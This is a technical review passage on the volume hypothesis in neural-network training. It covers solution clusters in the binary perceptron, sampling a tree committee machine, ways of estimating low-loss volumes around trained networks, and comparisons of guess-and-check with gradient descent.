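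Counting solutions gives each one the same weight, whether or not an algorithm could reach it. Barbier (2025), in *Finding the right path*, argues that this is why the standard calculations in physics describe the wrong solutions. Earlier researchers gave more weight to solutions with many others around them, but this helps only partly, because the surrounding solutions may themselves be isolated, leaving an algorithm no path through the region. Barbier therefore applied the same weighting to the neighbors, to the neighbors' neighbors, and so on, which favors solutions on long connected paths.

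For a given α, Barbier's calculation predicts the smallest κ at which such paths are stable. He also designed a Monte Carlo search, which makes small random changes and keeps those that pass a test, to look for solutions on connected paths. It found solutions down to about the predicted κ. Standard Monte Carlo fails to move through such regions in a short time. The calculation uses the replica method, a technique from physics that often gives correct answers but is not a proof.

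Gong and colleagues showed that stable algorithms that almost always succeed do not find isolated solutions. Other algorithms might sometimes find them, even if they can also reach the wide cluster. An algorithm is stable if a slight random disturbance of the examples changes only a vanishing share of its output. Kim and Roche's algorithm is stable, as are all algorithms that compute the weights as polynomials of moderate degree in the data.

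The proof supposes that a stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability S. After a slight disturbance of the examples, the algorithm's output has barely moved, so with the same probability there is exactly one solution in a small region around the old output. One can split this region into two parts so that the chances of finding a solution in each have a product of at least 2S²/9. Two nearby settings tend to satisfy the same constraints, so a solution in one part does not make a solution in the other less likely. Both parts therefore contain solutions with probability at least 2S²/9. Since this can happen only when there isn't exactly one solution,

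2S²/9 ≤ 1 − S

which gives S ≤ 0.842. By a similar argument, if the algorithm's chance of finding some solution approaches 1, its chance of finding an isolated one approaches 0.

This bound does not rule out an algorithm that finds isolated solutions 80% of the time and fails otherwise. Gong and colleagues leave lowering the bound towards 0 to future work. For the symmetric model, they could prove the result only for isolation over short distances, up to slightly less than √n changed weights. For the asymmetric model with normally distributed examples, their theorem and Gong and Li's together show that every stable algorithm that almost always succeeds ends at an atypical solution.

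The binary perceptron therefore shows that algorithms don't always end at the most numerous kind of solution. It can't be used to test the other half of the volume hypothesis, that numerous solutions generalize well, because its examples are random and contain no pattern to learn. Its isolated solutions also depend on the weights being discrete. If the weights were continuous, a solution that strictly satisfied every constraint would be surrounded by other solutions, and the volume of that neighborhood would matter as well as the number of solutions.

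### A network sampled like a physical system

Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network*, studied a network with continuous weights and one hidden layer, the tree committee machine. It divides its N inputs into K equal groups, and each of the K hidden units receives only one group. The output is

ŷ = sign[ (1/√K) Σₗ cₗ φ( √(K/N) Σᵢ wₗᵢxₗᵢ ) ]

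Here wₗᵢ is the weight from the i-th input in group l to hidden unit l, and φ is the activation function. The output weights cₗ are fixed at +1 for half the units and −1 for the other half. Most experiments used 1,000 inputs and 50 ReLU units, so each unit had 20 inputs and the network had 1,000 trainable weights. The inputs and labels were random. Reordering the hidden units doesn't produce trivial copies of a solution, because each unit has its own inputs.

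The energy U of a setting is its cross-entropy loss plus a small penalty on large weights. Zambon and colleagues sampled the weights with probability proportional to e^(−U/T), where T is a temperature. At low T, nearly all the probability lies where the energy is low. Their sampler, called hybrid Monte Carlo, repeats three steps:

1. Give the weights random velocities, which are larger at higher temperatures.
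2. Move the weights for a while as if they were a ball rolling without friction over a landscape of height U.
3. Compute the change ΔH in the total of U and the energy of motion. Accept the new position if ΔH is negative, and otherwise accept it with probability e^(−ΔH/T). If it is rejected, go back to the old position.

The rolling motion lets the sampler take long steps without landing on high ground. If the sampler runs for long enough, the share of time it spends in a region equals that region's share of the distribution, whatever the starting point. This fails in practice if the sampler can't leave the region where it started.

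### Spikes near the limit of gradient descent

Gradient descent stopped finding perfect fits at about α = 1.8 examples per weight, although earlier calculations show that solutions exist up to about 2.65. Zambon and colleagues first studied α = 1.8, with 1,800 examples for 1,000 weights, and trained networks for about ten million passes through the data. The resulting solutions were all nearly the same distance apart, with a cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two weight vectors) of about 0.6.

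When the sampler started from these solutions at low temperature, it stayed close to them. Two settings from the same run had a similarity near 1, while those from runs with different starts had a similarity of about 0.63. At temperatures above about 0.18, the sampler moved freely and this difference disappeared, but the networks then misclassified some examples.

To find out whether a path existed that the sampler had missed, the team used a double ratchet. Two copies of the network start at different solutions and follow the sampler's random motion. The ratchet keeps a record of d_min, the smallest distance d that the copies have reached so far, and adds an energy of

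(k/2)(d − d_min)² whenever d > d_min

where k sets the strength of the penalty. Nothing pulls the copies together. They can approach each other by chance, but the penalty resists any move that separates them again. Chance moves therefore bring them closer until they meet.

The copies met without crossing any significant energy barrier, and both classified every training example correctly throughout. Zambon and colleagues compared this with the direct route, a straight line rescaled at every point to keep the length of the weight vector constant. The barriers on such lines, whose heights they show only in graphs, were far above the average energy at that temperature. The energy averaged 0.068 where the copies met, compared with 0.085 at the gradient descent solutions.

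The team also pulled five gradient descent solutions toward their average with increasing force until the solutions merged into one point, which the team calls a center. Centers from different runs lay close together and had even lower energy. Direct lines between centers still crossed barriers, though much smaller ones, and winding low-energy paths avoided them.

| Settings compared at α = 1.8 | Cosine similarity |
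|---|---|
| Two gradient descent solutions | about 0.6 |
| A gradient descent solution and a ratchet meeting point | about 0.6 |
| Two centers | 0.90 |
| A gradient descent solution and a sample at medium temperature | 0.54 |
| A center or meeting point and a sample at medium temperature | 0.58 |

Zambon and colleagues conclude that the low-energy set consists of spikes around a narrow, uneven central region, with the gradient descent solutions on the spikes. So the spikes belong to one low-loss component, but the sampler doesn't leave the spike where it started. The path searches in large image classifiers did not show whether a network would ever move along a connecting path without being pulled towards a target, and this network did not do so at low temperature.

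The samples at medium temperature suggest that the center has little volume. They were spread around it but far from it, even though it has the lowest energy. At low temperature, the sampler gets stuck, so its runs don't show how the volume is divided between the spikes and the center.

### More weights per example

With α = 0.2 (200 examples for 1,000 weights), the sampler never got stuck. Two weight settings from the same run were no more similar than two from different runs. At the lowest temperatures, the barrier on the straight line between two samples disappeared, and the energy was lower between them than at either end. Zambon and colleagues describe this low-energy region as flat and easy to sample.

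These samples are not typical solutions, because cross-entropy favors networks that classify the examples by a wide margin. The team therefore used the replica method to calculate the training error between solutions drawn uniformly from all those without training errors. At α = 0.1, errors appear on the straight line between two typical solutions as soon as one leaves either end. This happens because a typical solution classifies some examples only just correctly, which is similar to the explanation for the binary perceptron. The result applies in the limit of a very large network. In a finite network, a small ball around any solution contains only solutions, because each example is classified correctly with some margin.

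Requiring a margin κ for every example reduces the errors along the line between two solutions, and a large enough κ eliminates them. Any two solutions above this margin lie in the same linear basin. A robust solution with a large enough margin also connects directly to typical solutions, so the whole solution set is star-shaped, with robust solutions at its core. Low-temperature samples under cross-entropy lie deep inside the core.

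A uniform draw and a low cross-entropy loss thus select different parts of the same solution set, as counting and searching do in the binary perceptron. Changing the loss changes the low-loss volume even when the network, the data and the set of perfect fits stay the same. A low cross-entropy threshold leaves mostly the core, while a threshold of zero errors also includes the typical solutions around it.

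In Lin and colleagues' star-shaped sets, training mostly found networks at the tips rather than in the core. The hidden units in these networks all receive the same inputs, so two runs can use different units for the same task, which puts barriers between their solutions. The tree committee machine excludes this by giving each unit its own inputs. Its output weights are also fixed, so rescaling a single unit changes the function. The machine's flat core therefore doesn't imply that ordinary networks with few examples per weight lack barriers between separate runs.

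The calculations also assume that the network has infinitely many inputs and hidden units, with far more inputs than hidden units, and that the solution set doesn't break up into separate groups. Zambon and colleagues partly tested these assumptions by sampling networks of increasing size at α = 0.2. As the networks grew, the measured loss along the direct lines approached the predicted curve.

To see whether random data caused the spikes, they trained a network with 32 hidden units on about 820 images of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. Each hidden unit received one row of the image. Gradient descent reached its limit at about 0.8 examples per weight, less than half the ratio for random data. The low-energy set near this limit was again spiky, with winding paths between its centers. The central region was wider, with an average similarity of 0.84 between centers, compared with 0.90 for random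 data. The energy along the paths was also more uneven.

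## Measured volumes of trained networks and what they compare

Researchers can't sample all the solutions of a large network, so those who study the volume hypothesis usually pick a few trained networks and estimate the volume of a region of parameter space around each one. The choice of region varies, but most estimates cover some part of a low-loss set, even when they are used to support a claim about attraction basins.

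### Judging an attraction basin by its curvature

Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, defined a basin of attraction by gradient flow and argued that networks generalize because the basins of good minima take up nearly all of the space in which training starts. As direct evidence, they trained LeNet on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 six times from each of four distributions of starting weights, and every trained network generalized well. For each network, 24 runs without a bad result show only that bad minima attract less than about 12% of starts, at 95% confidence, though everyday experience with training suggests a far smaller share.

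Wu and colleagues also wanted to compare individual minima, but ordinary training doesn't produce bad ones, so they made some by adding images with deliberately wrong labels to the training set. The resulting networks fit the original training images but did poorly on test images. For a small network with 3,781 weights, they added up the logarithms of the largest Hessian eigenvalues and treated a high total as a sign of a small basin. For a ResNet-32 with about half a million weights, they estimated the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, which is the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues. Both measures were higher at the bad minima.

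These numbers describe only the loss right at the minimum. Wu and colleagues concede that basin volume is a global quantity and that their measure is a rough estimate, based on the observation that large basins often have flat valleys. The ring of oscillators is a counterexample, because its stable states can have identical Hessians but basins of very different sizes. The curvature also couldn't separate minima that generalize equally well. Wu and colleagues call for a better, non-local measure.

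### The ellipsoid formula

Another definition of a basin joins the two used so far. It includes the weights that drain to the minimum under gradient flow and also have a loss below a threshold c. Near an isolated minimum with zero loss, a low threshold makes the first condition redundant. The volume is then approximately that of an ellipsoid:

V = ω_D · (2c)^(D/2) / √(det H)

Here ω_D is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in D dimensions, and det H is the product of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Doubling any eigenvalue doubles det H, whether that eigenvalue is tiny or huge. The Frobenius norm depends almost entirely on the huge ones, so it can put two minima in the wrong order by volume. Suppose one minimum has eigenvalues 100 and 0.01 and another has 10 and 10. The first has ten times the low-loss area of the second, but its Frobenius norm is also larger, at 100 compared with 14.

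In a trained network, many eigenvalues are zero, so the determinant is zero and the formula gives an infinite volume. Weight decay avoids this by adding its strength λ to every eigenvalue. Without weight decay, one can add a small constant by hand, which in effect limits how far the weights can move. With 500,000 flat directions, making this constant ten times smaller makes the volume 10²⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ times larger. This factor cancels when comparing two solutions with the same number of flat directions, but if one has 100 more than the other, the same change in the constant changes the ratio of their volumes by a factor of 10⁵⁰.

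### Measuring along random directions

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, avoided the Hessian and measured distances. They started at a trained network and moved in a random direction until the loss reached 0.1, then recorded the distance r. After 3,000 directions, they estimated the volume as

V = ω_D · average of r^D

They compared ordinary networks with "poisoned" ones, whose training had rewarded wrong answers on extra images. On photographs of house numbers, an ordinary ResNet-18 classified 97.1% of the test images correctly and a poisoned one 28.2%, although both classified every training image correctly. The regions around good minima had at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times the volume of those around bad ones. A small difference in width can produce such a ratio. In a network with 269,722 weights, the size of their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, a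 region 9% wider in every direction has 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times the volume.

Huang and colleagues used the result to argue that a random search is more likely to land in the attraction basin of a good minimum. But they had measured a low-loss region, which they say they chose because its volume is easy to compute. They end by asking how to correctly identify the attraction basins.

The measured region is a star region because the search along each direction stops where the loss first reaches the threshold. It leaves out low-loss weights that can be reached from the center only along a curved path. In the two-weight network with threshold 0.005, the low-loss strip on the positive branch has infinite area, but the star region around (1, 1) has an area of about 0.24.

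The star region around (10, 0.1) has the same area as the one around (1, 1). Multiplying u by 10 and dividing v by 10 maps the strip onto itself and keeps straight lines straight, so it maps one star region onto the other. It also preserves area. The sharpness is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), so gradient descent with step size 0.5 can settle at the first solution but not at the second. Star regions of equal area therefore don't imply that training is equally likely to end at either solution.

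In larger networks, rescaling can also change the volume of a star region. If a ReLU unit has 100 incoming weights, counting its bias, and 10 outgoing weights, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones multiplies the volume by 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷, without changing the function the network computes. Scaling each random direction to the size of the network's weights reduces this problem.

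*Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024) applies the same method to networks that model physical systems. It notes that training often ends at saddles, where the loss falls in some directions and the minimum has no well-defined radius. One can still measure where the loss crosses a fixed threshold, but the region is then not centered on a lowest point. The average radius settled after about 3,000 sampled directions, but the volume estimate may still be far off because it depends on the average of r^D rather than of r.

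### Why random directions miss most of the volume

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, show how large the error can be, using a 1,000-dimensional ellipsoid with 500 half-axes of length 1 and 500 of length 100. A random direction points partly along every axis, so the short axes limit the distance to the boundary to about 1.41. A ball with the same volume would have a radius of 10. A typical sample therefore underestimates the volume by about 850 orders of magnitude.

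An average over all possible directions would be correct because it would include the very few with enormous radii. A sample of a few thousand directions practically never includes one. In the experiments, the longest sampled radius contributed almost all of the estimate.

A large overestimate, by contrast, is almost impossible. The estimator is correct on average and never negative, so the chance that it exceeds the true volume by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰ is at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A higher estimate is therefore almost certainly better. Scherlis and Belrose raised their estimates by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. To find these directions in large networks, they used the running averages of squared gradients that Adam stores for each weight.

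They acknowledge that they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. This also limits comparisons between networks, because if two estimates are both lower bounds, the network with the higher estimate doesn't necessarily have the larger volume.

### A neighborhood defined by the network's outputs

Scherlis and Belrose reserve the word "basin" for all the weights that flow towards a low-loss region, and call the star region they measure a "neighborhood". The threshold can apply to the loss, but they mostly apply it to the KL divergence between the predictions of the original and altered networks, averaged over many inputs. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The usual threshold is 0.01 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms).

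The region therefore contains networks that give nearly the same answers as the original, including its wrong answers. It excludes any network whose predictions differ noticeably, even if that network has a lower loss. The region's volume measures how much of parameter space computes almost the same function, rather than how much of it fits the data.

Some of these neighborhoods have infinite ordinary volume. In one set of handwritten digits, for example, several pixels are always blank, so the weights attached to them can take any value without affecting the output. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight parameter space by the distribution from which training draws its starting weights. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that a random draw lands in the neighborhood of the trained network with a probability of

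1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸)

That is about 12 orders of magnitude for each of the network's roughly 31 million weights. The volume estimates the chance that an untrained network already behaves like the trained one, which is very different from the chance that training produces this behavior.

The weighting makes the result depend on the region's location as well as its size. Under a bell curve, the density five standard deviations from the center is about 270,000 times lower than at the center. A network's local volume can therefore fall during training just because its weights have grown. Scherlis and Belrose found that local volume fell during training. They interpret this as a sign that the network stores more information, since a smaller region takes more bits to specify.

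Scherlis and Belrose also compared an ordinary image classifier with a poisoned one. The poisoned network ended with the smaller volume, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' result, but it had the larger volume for about the first 30,000 training steps. Scherlis and Belrose attribute the reversal to the poisoned data, which slowed learning at first and led to overfitting later.

### More training data, smaller regions

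In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained some networks on a small dataset and others on more data, without poisoning any of them, then measured every network's star region using the loss on the small dataset. In one experiment, the small dataset contained 60 of MNIST's 60,000 training images. Networks trained on those 60 images had larger star regions than networks trained on all 60,000, but they classified about 67.5% of test images correctly, compared with 97.7% for the networks trained on the full set.

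The larger region thus belonged to the network that generalized worse. Fan and colleagues still regard the result as support for a bias towards volume, because training on the small dataset finds the minimum with the larger region. They think more data helps by changing the loss so that the previously large regions shrink or disappear. But the result contradicts the simpler idea that a flatter minimum always generalizes better.

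Each volume estimate uses 500 directions. As in Scherlis and Belrose's experiments, the estimate depends almost entirely on the longest radius. For MNIST, most other summaries of the radii, such as the average, gave the same ranking, so the ranking doesn't depend on one direction that happened to have a long radius.

Fan and colleagues defend the star region as a deliberately local measure, because the full low-loss volume may be infinite and the networks in one connected low-loss set can differ greatly on test data. The star region at least describes the surroundings of one trained network. This makes it a reasonable way to study how robust that network is to changes in its weights, but it is not the set of starting weights from which training leads to that network.

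Another local measure uses distance instead of straight lines. *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026) estimates the local entropy, the logarithm of the effective volume of solutions at a fixed distance from a trained network. Weights at that distance count for more when their loss is lower. The loss may rise between the trained network and those weights, so the measure can include solutions beyond a barrier.

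| Measurement | Region or quantity | Limit | Claim about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | curvature at the minimum | none | attraction basins |
| Huang and colleagues | star region | loss of 0.1 | attraction basins |
| Scherlis and Belrose | star region, weighted by the starting distribution | mostly 0.01 nats of change in output | how much of parameter space a function occupies |
| Fan and colleagues | star region | loss of 0.1, or 0.01 for modular arithmetic | which minima training finds |
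| *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* | shell around a trained network | fixed distance | the loss landscape near that network |

### How fast the volume shrinks with the threshold

The local learning coefficient describes how fast the low-loss volume near a minimum shrinks as the threshold falls. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with models whose solutions are not isolated points. Let V(c) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most c above the minimum. For small c, leaving out logarithmic factors,

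V(c) ≈ K · c^λ

The exponent λ is the coefficient and is unrelated to the λ of weight decay. In one dimension, a loss of x² stays below c on an interval of width 2c^(1/2), so the coefficient is ½. For x⁴, the width is 2c^(1/4) and the coefficient is ¼. At c = 10⁻⁸, the two widths are 0.0002 and 0.02. With a lower coefficient, more of the volume remains at low thresholds.

With D weights, the coefficient is D/2, less ½ for each exactly flat direction, as in the ellipsoid formula. A direction in which the loss grows as x⁴ lowers it by only ¼. The Hessian has a zero eigenvalue in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

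The word "nearby" matters because one connected valley can have different coefficients in different places. For example, the loss x²y⁴ is zero on both axes, which cross at the origin. Close to (0, 1), the loss is about x², so the coefficient is ½. Close to (1, 0), it is about y⁴, so the coefficient is ¼. A neighborhood of (0, 1) large enough to include part of the other axis also gives ¼, because the part whose volume shrinks most slowly dominates at low thresholds. Measuring the whole component would therefore give both points the same coefficient. The mathematical definition avoids this by using a small enough neighborhood. Practical estimates add a term that keeps the sampled weights near the trained network, and researchers choose its strength.

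The coefficient also leaves out the constant K, so it doesn't determine which of two regions is larger at a given threshold. In the interval example from the start, the V has coefficient 1 and the flat-bottomed valley has coefficient 0, but the V is wider at every threshold between ⅓ and 1. For this reason, Scherlis and Belrose prefer to estimate V(c) itself over a range of thresholds.

For Pythia, their estimates grew roughly as c^(D/2), as if no direction were flat, but studies of the local learning coefficient find lower exponents. They suspect the difference comes from using KL divergence or from the weighting. The sampling may also contribute, because a random direction always points partly along the steep axes. The radius r along it therefore grows as √c, and r^D grows as c^(D/2), however many other directions are flat.

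### From low-loss volume to the chance of an outcome

The two kinds of volume are linked by the training map. Let F be this map, μ the distribution of starting weights and R a region of parameter space. The chance that training ends in R is

P(end in R) = μ(F⁻¹(R)), where F⁻¹(R) = {θ₀ : F(θ₀) is in R}

The preimage F⁻¹(R) is the set of starting points that training carries into R, and its measure is μ(F⁻¹(R)). The low-loss share is μ(R), the measure of R itself. Before the first step, F leaves every point where it is, so the two measures are equal. Training then changes μ(F⁻¹(R)) but not μ(R).

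Under gradient flow, the volume of a small patch of weights shrinks at a relative rate equal to the Hessian's trace, the sum of its eigenvalues. Running the flow backwards expands the patch at the same rate. A region's preimage can therefore be far larger than the region itself if the paths into it pass through areas of high curvature. The preimage's size depends on the curvature along the entire path, not only at the end.

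Two bowls, each with two weights x and y, show how this affects a comparison. The loss is ½(x² + 0.01y²) in the flat bowl and ½(x² + y²) in the steep one. Each bowl is a separate landscape that extends forever, and R is the set where the loss is at most 0.01. R is an ellipse with half-axes of 0.14 and 1.41 in the flat bowl, and a circle with a radius of 0.14 in the steep one.

Along a direction with curvature λ, flow for a time t multiplies the distance from the minimum by e^(−λt). The preimage is therefore e^(λt) times as wide as R in that direction, and its area is e^(t · trace) times as large. At time 5, this area factor is 156 for the flat bowl and about 22,000 for the steep one.

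| Area | Flat bowl | Steep bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Low-loss region | 0.63 | 0.063 |
| Starts that reach it by time 5 | 98 | 1,384 |
| The same, if each bowl ends 10 units from its minimum | 57 | 314 |
| Starts that reach it by time 200 in these finite bowls | 314 | 314 |

The flat bowl has ten times the low-loss area, but the steep one has drawn in 14 times as many starting points by time 5. The order reverses at about time 2.3 because points move slowly along the flat direction, covering only about 5% of their distance to the minimum in five units of time.

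In an unbounded bowl, every starting point eventually reaches the low-loss set, so both preimages grow without limit, but real basins have edges. If each formula holds only within 10 units of the minimum, the steep bowl's preimage fills its whole disc by time 4.3 and the flat bowl's by time 196. After that, both attract the same area. If the flat bowl extended for 20 units instead, it would eventually attract four times as much area as the steep one. This final ratio depends only on where the basins end, which can't be determined from the Hessian or the low-loss area.

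Measuring an attraction basin directly takes a different procedure. For packed disks, Suryadevara and colleagues tied a random walk to the minimum with an imaginary spring, stiff enough at first that 90% of the sampled points lay in the basin. They then sampled with weaker springs and finally with none, kept only points from which descent led back to the minimum, and used the samples to estimate the basin's volume. The walks took between 500,000 and 2 million steps. For a network, checking where descent leads from each point would take a complete training run. Scherlis and Belrose instead suggest estimating the preimage from the Jacobian of the training map, the matrix that describes how each final weight responds to each starting weight.

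### The strong hypothesis and the one between basins

Scherlis and Belrose state the volume hypothesis in several forms. In the strong form, training draws a network from the Bayesian posterior, so the probability density at θ is proportional to

ρ(θ) · e^(−L(θ))

where ρ is the density before training, based on the starting distribution and any penalty on the weights. Among weights with the same loss, only ρ would then matter, and each kind of solution would appear in proportion to the space it occupies. The optimizer would have no preferences of its own.

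They think this form is probably false for real networks. In the flat bowl, for example, a density that depends only on the loss would be ten times as wide along y as along x, but gradient flow from a round cloud of starting points produces a density 141 times as wide by time 5. Adding noise of equal strength in all directions would eventually bring the ratio to ten, but the noise in real training is stronger in steep directions.

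Under the weaker form, the optimizer may distort the distribution inside each basin, but the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the measure of the neighborhood that contains it. The two bowls violate this form at time 5 if the starting density is uniform.

Scherlis and Belrose also propose a version that doesn't require exact proportionality. For two disjoint low-loss regions A and B, they split the ratio of the outcomes into two factors:

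P(A)/P(B) = [μ(A)/μ(B)] · [density ratio]

The density ratio measures how much more strongly training concentrates weights in A than in B. On this version of the claim, the volume ratio should have more influence than the density ratio, even at the end of training. This version also fails in the example, where the volume ratio is 10 and the density ratio is 1/141. A two-dimensional example proves nothing about large networks, but it shows that an experiment would have to measure both ratios. Even when the volume ratio is 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, the density ratio could be just as extreme, because it is also a product over many dimensions.

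Comparing basins requires a way to tell one from another. If all solutions lie in one low-loss component, as they provably do in some very wide networks, that component has a single volume. Star regions around different trained networks don't divide it up, because they can overlap and leave gaps. Their shares of volume need not add up to the component's share, so they aren't probabilities of separate outcomes.

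In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) instead divide solutions by how well they do on new data. They define the hypothesis as the claim that, among all weights with zero training error, those that also do well on new data occupy most of the volume. This definition makes sense whether the solutions form one component or many. Pakman and colleagues note that it differs from the definitions of Scherlis and Belrose and of Fan and colleagues. They also doubt that volume is a basic explanation, because which solutions generalize depends on the new data. They regard an architectural bias towards simple functions as more fundamental.

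The volume around one network isn't enough to test a claim about classes of solutions. Fan and colleagues make this point about exceptions in their own results. In modular arithmetic and in a task with points on a spiral, training on enough data found minima with smaller star regions than some of the alternatives. Many small minima of the same kind could still occupy more space in total than one large minimum, so these exceptions don't refute the hypothesis. But the same argument makes the hypothesis hard to refute by measuring single networks, because a larger region around the trained network counts in its favor, while a smaller one may only mean that there are more minima like it.

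The same reply weakens the evidence from poisoned networks. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign ten classes to 10,000 test images, and nearly all of them are bad. Nobody knows how many of these assignments a network could produce while fitting its training data. If there are enough, the bad solutions could match the good ones in total volume even though each is 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times smaller.

### Drawing networks until one fits

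Guess and check redraws all the weights until the training loss falls below a threshold, which directly measures the total volume of the sublevel set, the weights with loss below that threshold. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that the accepted weights are a single draw from the starting distribution restricted to this set, which means that numerous small minima count in proportion to their combined volume. The method doesn't require a trained network, a star region or a choice of neighborhood.

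Guess and check is practical only for tiny datasets because it needs so many draws. If a network's answers were coin flips, fitting 32 examples with two classes would take about 4 billion draws. As Alexander and colleagues recount, Chiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks found by guess and check generalize about as well as those trained by gradient descent. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison in 2024 and found that guess and check generalized worse, especially in wide networks. They traced the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues had initialized the networks and normalized the loss.

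By contrast, Yang and colleagues used methods from molecular simulation in 2026 and found support for the volume hypothesis. In many of their models, the most common solutions generalized at least as well as those from carefully tuned training. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples, and Yang and colleagues had used far more, so Pakman and colleagues tested whether the amount of data explains the disagreement.

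Their networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each equal to +1 or −1, so volume means the number of settings. They trained on 30, 300 or 600 images from MNIST or FashionMNIST. Guess and check would never finish in most of these cases. They estimated the number of settings g(A, Q) with A correct training answers and Q correct test answers by a random walk instead, using the Wang–Landau algorithm:

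1. Flip a few weights, typically three to nine, and compute the new A and Q.
2. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(old)/g(new)), using the current estimates of g. This favors combinations of accuracies that seem rare.
3. Multiply the estimate of g for the current combination by a factor f greater than 1, which makes the walk less likely to return there.
4. When the walk has visited all the combinations about equally often, replace f with its square root and continue. Stop when f is almost exactly 1.

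The solutions that fit every training image were heavily concentrated around one test accuracy, so guess and check would almost certainly give that accuracy. Gradient training did better, but its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and the architecture matters more when data are plentiful. The largest training set had only 600 images, so the trend may not hold at the sizes used in practice.

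Similar test accuracy also doesn't mean that the two methods find the same solutions. In the binary perceptron, voting algorithms end in a cluster of solutions that guess and check would almost never find. The experiment therefore more strongly supports the claim that common solutions generalize well than the claim that training finds them because they are common.

Alexander and colleagues proved that the answer can also depend on the shape of the network. In their problem, the learner must recover a large, low-rank matrix from a limited number of weighted sums of its entries. The model is a product of several weight matrices, with or without an activation function between them. With an odd activation such as tanh, or with none, guess and check gets worse as the matrices get wider, and in the limit it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. Without an activation, and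 with the product scaled to a fixed size, greater depth improves guess and check until it recovers the matrix perfectly.

The case without an activation function helps explain both results. Each entry of a very wide random product is a sum of many independent terms, so the entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve, and measuring some of them gives no information about the rest. A product of many random matrices, by contrast, is close to a matrix of rank 1, so a deep model is biased toward low-rank answers even before training.

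Gradient descent generalized well at every width and depth tested. In wide models, its solutions therefore make up a small share of the low-loss set. Gradient descent also started from small random weights, whereas guess and check drew weights from a distribution of ordinary size. The two procedures differ in both μ and F, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the descent.
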